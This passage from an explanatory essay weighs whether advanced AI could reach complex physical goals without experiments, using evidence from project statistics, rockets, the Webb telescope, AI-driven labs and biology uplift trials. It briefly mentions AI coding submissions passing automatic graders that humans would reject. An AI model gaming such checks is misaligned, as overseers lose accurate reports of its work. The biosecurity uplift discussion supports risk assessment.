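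As evidence, Amodei says that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Some of that delay was due to missing experimental evidence, though, since researchers didn't show until 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. The AI he describes also does more than think, since it orders materials, controls laboratory equipment and tells people which experiments to run.

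Jones (2025) turned Amodei's phrase into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Research consists of many tasks, and the slow ones hold back the rest. An earlier study had estimated how strongly they do so in a typical field. With that estimate, if AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

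1/(1 − s)²

One factor of 1/(1 − s) is there because those tasks no longer cause delays, and the other because researchers can spend the money they save on the remaining tasks. If s is one third, infinite intelligence makes progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of those tasks, because the rest require things like buildings and microscopes, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Infinite skill at a quarter of researchers' current tasks could make progress up to four times as fast, and at 90% of them, up to 225 times as fast. Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. The model also implies that progress stops if a necessary task gets no effort, so even an infinitely intelligent planner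 would make no progress without access to a necessary experiment. But the model doesn't determine which experiments are necessary, which is the point in dispute.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the data an AI would need do not exist for most tasks. A better AI that learns more from each example, the usual reply to this problem, would not help where there are no examples. What people write about a task is often commentary on it, and Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games.

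Reed also does not think that an AI could make up for this by practising in simulations, because it would be grading itself on tests that only approximate the real task. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. Reed notes that in one popular test of coding ability, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted.

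Reed's strongest examples involve people, as in elections, negotiations and markets, where the answer may depend on preferences nobody has expressed yet. Materials don't change their behaviour in response to a plan, and people have already recorded useful measurements of many of them. Reed's argument is therefore weaker for most engineering, but it still applies to the kind of machine Yudkowsky imagines, for which few measurements exist.

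In a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith discussed a conjecture by François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, that people are already fairly close to the best possible use of information. On this view, improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, with little left to improve once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. That is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim about Einstein. Smith takes the conjecture seriously but adds that some parts of nature may follow patterns that an AI could learn and use even though they are too complicated for any person to grasp. Language seems to follow such patterns, since AI models learned to write fluently after linguists had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. AlphaFold also counts against Chollet's conjecture, at least in its field, because the measured protein structures contained far more information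 about folding than biologists had managed to extract.

### Fewer experiments, or none?

Most of the evidence that thinking can replace experiments shows only that better thinkers need fewer of them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from AI agents that are free to experiment. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA gave agents instruments and placed them in five simulated worlds with laws unlike ours. Each world had about five hidden rules. In the best of three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in a world about cause and effect. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, genetics or physics. Newer models scored far higher than those from six months earlier, but every agent had to experiment because it could not have learned from reading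 which laws ARIA had chosen.

Needing no new experiments is a much stronger condition. A planner can meet it if existing records settle everything that matters, or if the design will work despite whatever remains unknown. Designers of new circuit boards often meet it. Nobody has shown that designers of molecular factories can, and the burden of proof is on those who say an AI could build one at the first attempt. Sceptics haven't proved this impossible either. To do so, they would have to identify a fact that every workable design depends on and that can't be inferred from existing data.

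Even so, a large reduction in the number of experiments would weaken the sceptics' case. *Making Nanobots* is reassuring because it argues that the AI would need years of help from leading laboratories, whose staff could notice what was happening and stop. That reassurance depends on how many experiments are necessary and how difficult they are. If an AI could reduce a project from 10,000 difficult experiments to ten simple ones, it would still need feedback, but one person might be able to provide it.

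## How often do designs work when they are first tried?

Most first attempts draw on earlier tests of the parts or of something similar. A success rate therefore means little unless one knows what people had already tried and what counted as success.

### Large projects

The best-known figures come from the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues at Oxford, who compare what planners promised with what they delivered. The latest are in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), where Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier reports that half of the projects met their budget, 8% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The journalist Dan Gardner, another co-author, gave almost the same percentages to Mind Tools (2023) when the database held 16,000 projects.

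An earlier estimate for very large projects was lower still. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) assumed that one megaproject in ten meets each of the three targets, and multiplied those rates to estimate that one in a thousand meets all three. This treats the targets as independent, but late projects also tend to cost more, so the real figure is probably higher.

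The half a percent figure measures how well planners predicted cost, time and benefits, so it is weaker support than it seems for the claim that complex plans probably fail. A planner can get all three wrong and still build something that works. Budzier's example is the Sydney Opera House, which was finished very late and far over budget and is now one of the most famous buildings in the world. He also describes a German supermarket chain that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won awards, but 15 months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

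The differences between types of project are more useful. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, leaving out inflation. These are some of their 23 types:

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
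| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the pattern by modularity. A solar farm consists of one small unit repeated many times, whereas most nuclear plants are designed for a single site. That fits the stored feedback explanation, because by the time a company builds a solar farm, manufacturers have made and tested the same panel in huge numbers. But a solar farm is also much simpler than a reactor, so the comparison isn't clean. Roads aren't built from identical units, but builders have had a lot of practice with them, and they do fairly well too.

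Budzier also reports that most projects spend 3% to 5% of their cost on planning, while those that meet all their targets spend 20% to 30%. This is some evidence that thinking ahead helps. But planning a tunnel includes drilling into the ground to see what is there, so planning budgets pay for feedback as well as thinking.

### New rockets

Rockets give a clearer test, because a rocket that doesn't reach orbit has plainly failed. According to Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), which draws on a launch database, 18 of the 40 new rockets flown since 2010 failed on their first flight (45%). Seven of 26 failed on their second (27%) and one of 18 on their third (6%).

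Part of that improvement arises because five of the 18 rockets that failed had not flown again by March 2025, so they could not lower the later success rates. Of the 13 that did fly again, eight succeeded on the second flight. The teams were the same and the designs were nearly the same; the main difference was that the teams could learn from the first failure.

The failure rate of new rockets on their first flights has hardly changed in decades. In 2006 The Space Review examined the first launch of every rocket family and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) put losses among new rockets at 50% since 1990. Engineers' computers became vastly more powerful over the same period, but any benefit from better simulation may be hidden because many recent rockets were the first their makers had built. Experienced firms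 might now do better than they used to, but these figures can't separate the effect of better simulation from that of inexperience.

For comparison, *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) counted rocket errors on 52 of 795 American orbital flights between 1980 and 2015, about 6.5%. Most of those rockets had flown before. Only 35% of the errors came from design, while 48% came from what the paper calls process, which covers mistakes in manufacturing, assembly, repair and software. A perfect designer would not have prevented most of these process mistakes unless the design also made them harder to make.

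A new rocket is slightly more likely than not to work on its first flight, which is better than the sceptics' claim about complex physical goals would suggest. But its builders have already fired the engines many times on the ground, and nobody has a figure for rockets launched without any testing.

### The James Webb telescope

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope in December 2021 toward a point about a million miles away, where nobody could go and repair it. The telescope was too big to fit in any rocket unfolded, so it had to travel folded and then open its parts in space, including a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court.

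NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, wrote that deploying the James Webb Space Telescope would take about 50 movements with 344 single points of failure, meaning items that had to work and had no backup. That was about three times as many as in a Mars landing, according to the passage quoted in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021).

Under the pⁿ rule, each of the 344 items must be about 99.97% reliable (0.9^(1/344)) for the telescope to have a 90% chance that all of them work. That chance would drop to 71% if each item were 99.9% reliable. With 99% reliability, which would be excellent for most human activities, it would be 3%.

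Engineers can't reach 99.97% reliability through careful desk work alone. The James Webb Space Telescope relied on 178 release devices, which held parts in place during launch and released them on an electrical signal. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports that the supplier's original reliability figure used no data from tests or earlier missions. A more careful calculation gave a significantly lower figure. In late 2019 one of the devices failed during testing, and the supplier redesigned it.

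Under assumptions that Kalia and colleagues call conservative, the estimated reliability of each device was then 99.94% to 99.96%, depending on the type. If all 178 had to work and their failures were independent, the chance of success for the release devices alone was only 90% to 93%, even after all that effort. Their real reliability may well have been better.

Tests turned up many other faults. Dozens of screws on the sunshield came loose when engineers shook it. Workers also damaged the telescope by cleaning valves with the wrong solvent and by wiring a test so that it sent too much voltage into some components. An independent review found that human errors had cost $600 million and caused 18 months of delay. NASA's *Stress Tests* recounts that a vibration test in 2016 briefly led the team to believe they had broken part of the structure. By early 2022, some 20,000 people had worked on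 the project over almost two decades, according to *The James Webb telescope had 344 'single point failures' before launch* (Shapiro, 2022).

Engineers could not rehearse the Webb telescope's unfolding under real conditions. The whole telescope was too large to unfold in a vacuum chamber, and on the ground gravity pulled the sunshield out of shape however they tried to support it. Gravity might also have masked problems, for instance by keeping a cable taut that would go slack in space. Two NASA engineers who assessed the remaining risk a year before launch describe their reasoning in *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (Aerospace America, 2022).

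No test of the sunshield had gone entirely to plan, and each one had led to some repair or improvement. The two engineers nevertheless advised against testing until it worked perfectly, because folding and unfolding wore out the material and more and more of the recent faults came from the testing itself. They judged that another test would probably do more harm than good. They put the chance that some unnoticed interaction would ruin the mission in NASA's lowest band, 0.1% to 2%.

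Everything then worked. Even the unfolding involved feedback, since controllers on Earth watched the data and could stop between steps. At New Year they delayed tightening the sunshield while they investigated motors that were running warmer than expected.

Both sceptics and their opponents can cite this case. The telescope worked at the first attempt, in conditions nobody could reproduce, although nobody had ever tested the complete system the way it would fly. That is evidence against the claim that a complex physical plan can't work without a trial of the whole. But the designers had to rely on reasoning alone only for what the tests did not cover. The tests revealed loose screws and a faulty type of release device, which the designers had not known about and which would otherwise have gone up with the telescope. The project also went about 450% over budget, according to strategy+business'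 *Why do large projects go over budget?*, so in Flyvbjerg's terms it was a failure even though the telescope worked.

### Planning a puzzle before the first move

The telescope's engineers knew roughly how uncertain they were, but people who plan alone, without tests, may not. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, describes an informal exercise with the game *Baba Is You*, in which players solve puzzles by pushing words around to change the rules. Players normally learn by trying things, but Raemon told people to write out a complete solution before making a move, give a probability for each step, and aim to get it right the first time.

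Three junior AI safety researchers did the exercise separately. Each studied a level and decided it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each then put the chance of that assumption at about 70%, tried the plan and failed. They picked a new assumption, said 70% again (one of them dropped to 60% at one point) and failed again. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If their estimates had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 40,000.

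Their mistake was believing an assumption because they needed it to be true. They kept doing this after they failed, because they learned only that one assumption was wrong, and the next one felt just as necessary.

A later group, which included some more experienced people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third gave even odds of success on each of three attempts and failed all three. This person was shaken more by how unexpected the errors were than by failing.

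The exercise involved only a handful of people and a game designed to mislead, as Raemon acknowledges. But every level has a solution and the player can see the whole level, which is more than most real planners get. The results give no reason to think that a much better planner would fail at these puzzles, but they do suggest that a planner's certainty is unreliable until someone has checked it against results.

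In a comment on a related post, Vaintrob drew a different lesson, that we should avoid having to win complicated games in one shot if possible. This also applies to an AI, because although the exercise banned small trials, a planner in the real world would look for a plan that allowed them.

### AI-designed proteins and drugs

Protein designers measure first-time success by the hit rate, which is the share of designs that do what the designer intended when a laboratory makes and tests them. Usually this means sticking to a chosen target molecule. The team behind BindCraft, a free design program, reported in 2025 hit rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target, with an average of 46%. Antibodies are harder to design. The company Chai Discovery reported a hit rate of about 16% for its Chai-2 model that year and said this was more than a hundred times what earlier computational methods had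 achieved.

Chai tested up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets and got at least one hit for half of the targets. If each design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs would produce at least one hit 97% of the time. The failures therefore clustered by target, with some targets yielding several hits and others none. METR's agents similarly tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

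These results are impressive for designs nobody had made before, and they are evidence against any general claim that new molecular designs fail when first tried. But they depend on the archive of measured protein structures, as AlphaFold did, and sticking to a target is a much narrower task than working as part of a molecular machine.

Drug trials test designs in a much more complicated system, the human body. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe in a small number of people, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry average. Too few drugs had finished phase III, the large trials that regulators normally require, to calculate a success rate.

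With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The pattern still makes sense. Chemists know a lot about which molecules tend to be toxic or break down too fast, so a program can learn to avoid them. But often nobody knows whether blocking a particular protein will help patients with a particular disease until they try it. All of these drugs had been through laboratory and animal tests before any patient took them, so 21 out of 24 isn't a success rate for untested designs.

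### GPT-5 and the automated laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a study that combined design and feedback over several rounds. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without the living cells. The best mixture is hard to predict because its many ingredients affect one another.

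In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 write the mixtures as data files. Software checked that the laboratory could make them, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results before designing the next batch. Each plate held up to 78 different mixtures. In the table, cost is per litre of mixture, and yield is how much protein the mixture made.

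| Round | Plates | What was new | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No results yet, only what GPT-5 knew from training | Usable mixtures, noisy measurements |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | Internet, a computer, a paper by the previous record-holders, fuller data, better DNA and cell extract | Large gains in cost and yield |
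| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | An expert checklist for choosing among designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

The first round comes closest to testing what a model can do by thought alone. GPT-5 had no example mixtures or results to work from, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes its designs as usable but not yet optimal. That round was open-loop but far from one-shot, because the laboratory tried 7,502 different mixtures, while someone following a single written recipe would have tried only one.

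Before GPT-5 saw the record-holders' paper, it had also learned enough from other reading to suggest several ingredients that they had found important. But it beat their result only after reading the paper. In round 4, many of its mixtures cost less per gram of protein than the previous best on the same type of plate.

The Decoder points out that several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. Smith and colleagues also had no comparison group in which GPT-5 kept designing without seeing results. The study shows that the whole arrangement improved, but it doesn't measure how much feedback contributed.

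After six rounds, the best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000 mixtures, while the paper reports 29,527 for the six rounds.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the 40%. Cell extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of the record-holders' mixture, and the laboratory's standard set-up fixed the amounts of both at lower levels than the record-holders had used. The cost of a litre of mixture fell by about 23%, mostly because of these two ingredients. GPT-5 still found mixtures that gave a high yield with less of them. The $698 also comes from the record-holders' published figures, since nobody made the two mixtures side by side.

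People did much of the work in the loop. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs for the robots, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought the ingredients GPT-5 asked for. In the first round, repeat measurements of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. If this had continued, GPT-5 would have been learning largely from noise. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its notes, but people tested the solutions by hand and changed them until the typical variation fell to 17%.

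People also tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' small wells, probably in part because less oxygen reached it there. A planner who knew the recipe but not the container could have been wrong about the yield by a factor of about ten.

GPT-5 made few gross errors. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had a fundamental flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left only two ingredients in the mixtures, so they made no protein. But the checking software had already rejected some designs. To allow for this, the team asked for twice as many as it needed. Without such a filter, a model would pass on more of its mistakes to the person following its instructions.

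The result also carried over only partly to other proteins. The mixtures had been found by trial and error for one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best on 12 others, a standard test detected only six of them, and a second test detected nine.

### The disputed A-Lab results

The loop also depends on measuring success correctly. In November 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials. Calculations had predicted that 58 new compounds would be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each, based on published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument recorded a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A program compared this with the pattern expected for the target compound, and if too little of the target had formed, the system tried another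 recipe.

The Berkeley team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days. Even by that count, only 37% of the 355 recipes it tried produced their target, so the lab often needed more than one attempt to make a compound.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reviewed the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions were also flawed because they gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. The result is frequently a material that chemists already know. Palgrave and Schoop's team thought this explained about two thirds of the claimed successes.

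Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, defended the work. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defence is reasonable for the robots, which made and tested hundreds of samples with little help, but it doesn't support the count of new materials.

More rounds would not have exposed the error, because the program was looking for the ordered crystal that the calculations had predicted. When it found a similar pattern, it recorded a success and the A-Lab made no further attempts. The critics caught the error because they knew what else could produce that pattern. GPT-5 had easier feedback in the Ginkgo study, where the test protein glows and every plate included samples of known concentration for comparison.

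## What happens when people carry out a model's written instructions?

In the Ginkgo study, robots measured out GPT-5's mixtures exactly as it had written them. But people who ask a model how to do something usually have to carry out the instructions by hand. They have to understand the text, have or learn the necessary skills, and notice when something has gone wrong. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from a trial with beginners in a biology laboratory.

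### Eight weeks in the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the kinds of work the trial involved. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous biological questions.

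In the summer of 2025 the participants worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks imitated the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a safe virus that can't reproduce by itself. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

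The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, breaks the results down by task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
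| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. If models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant gap. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because access to models was assigned at random, but people chose whether to keep attending. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

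Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further through them, even when the models didn't help them finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning.

### What nine successes can tell us

One group had four successes and the other had five, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

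Hong and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a difference between success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but it was too small for the rates that actually occurred. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The matching upper ends of the two intervals are a coincidence.) The estimated probability that the models helped at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did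 not make the average beginner five or ten times as likely to succeed.

The average may hide large differences between people, though. If success at one task had been independent of success at the others, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture. But even allowing for that, success was concentrated in a few people who were good at all the tasks, and multiplying the average rates would have badly underestimated their number.

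People in the trial's model group could consult the models throughout the eight weeks. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or more than 800 each in total, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. They could describe a failure, get a new suggestion and try again the next day. So they had feedback while they worked and between attempts, as well as the feedback stored in the models and on the internet, but about 95% of them still didn't complete the core tasks. Beginners who received a single set of instructions and couldn't ask questions would presumably have done worse, but nobody has tested that.

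### Much better answers on a computer

Models of the same generation helped beginners far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

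Both comparisons somewhat overstate how well the beginners did. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models did improve the beginners' accuracy, but *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that it rose from only about 5% to 17%, so the beginners with models still got most answers wrong.

The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't getting the models' best performance. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were helping less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

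A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory looked more encouraging for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the internet-only group, but its own counts add up to two.

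Experts also stepped in when anyone got stuck, so these rates don't show what people could have done with the model alone. The pilot is more useful for what the staff saw while preparing it. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. The invented button was a mild error because anyone at the machine could see that it wasn't there, but a beginner would find an invented ingredient much harder to spot.

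### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between what a model can write and what people can do with it in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, skill learned by doing that written instructions don't fully convey. A person can read a correct account of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found nobody who had managed it from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

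Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, in which people improve by failing repeatedly with an experienced person's guidance. On this account, a beginner mainly lacks feedback. A mentor sees a mistake as it happens, but a model can respond only to what the beginner notices and thinks to mention.

Some results from the trial fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work conveyed something that text did not. The cell culture results fit poorly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

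*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. That would explain why eight weeks was enough for many people to learn cell culture but not the rest. As evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, the paper cites the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022. Most of those students had teachers, however, so the figure is better evidence of how many people already have such skills than of how easily someone could learn them alone.

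A recount of the cloning results suggests that many people failed before laboratory skill mattered. Participants had to work out which of the supplied materials to use, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the laboratory work. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle.

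For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had asked for several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So 31 of the 48 failures involved a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully the person carried it out.

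Some of those 31 people might also have failed with a correct plan. Those who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else. In the internet group, 18% completed the same task, slightly more than in the model group. The models' advice on cloning was often wrong, but it didn't leave people clearly worse off than searching for themselves.

Why beginners fail affects how much better models would help. A more capable model can correct wrong instructions, but better instructions won't help much if beginners lack the manual skill to carry them out. The recount suggests that both problems were substantial in this task, and that bad instructions caused more of the failures than the original count implied.

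### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Models and internet |
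|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' estimates were the furthest off, even for beginners without AI. Perhaps people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was at first, which would be another effect of tacit knowledge. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups may also be partly due to chance.

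Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasters had mostly overestimated the models by a wide margin, so the small change suggests that they didn't think the risk depended mainly on beginners with chatbots.

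Forecasters thought the risk depended to some extent on how well beginners did with models. They gave a median risk of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median predictions for the model group's success rate were 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that many of the failures came from bad advice, which is the part of the problem that newer models are most likely to fix.

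### Would newer models do better?

The trial began in June 2025, so most of its results come from models that are now about a year and a half old. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. This is a common problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months before publication. Hong and colleagues were quick by that standard, publishing about eight months after the trial started.

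A researcher who helped run the trial wrote on METR's site that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The researcher proposed running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model still predict what people can do. Staff time is apparently a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark.

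As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the 2025 conversations and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could help beginners a lot, since many of them ask bad questions.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan one kind of laboratory work, finds that frontier models handle many individual operations but do not yet reliably combine them into a complete plan that someone could carry out. Of 142 plans that passed an automatic check, 34 failed a fuller review, usually because they gave no workable way to get from the supplied materials to the finished product. The failed plans typically read as complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could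 see the mistake, so a beginner can't judge a plan by how convincing it sounds. This doesn't contradict the recount, because writing a whole plan is harder than choosing the right items from a list.

Newer models also have trouble deciding what to do next, which matters when the first attempt fails. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions, without the outcomes, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. These were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing an equally good alternative. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted past experiments well, and that a one-sentence hint was often enough to get them to use knowledge they already had. An experienced scientist could give that hint,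 but a beginner probably couldn't.

Interpreting experimental results is another weak point. A beginner who photographs a failed experiment needs a model that can interpret a messy picture, but existing tests mostly use clean images chosen for scientific papers. To address this, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test in November 2026 with 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI also commissioned or ran more ambitious tests for GPT-6.2. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, though only in simulation.

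Scientists' own experience is consistent with this. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers now use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work.

### Are beginners the right people to test?

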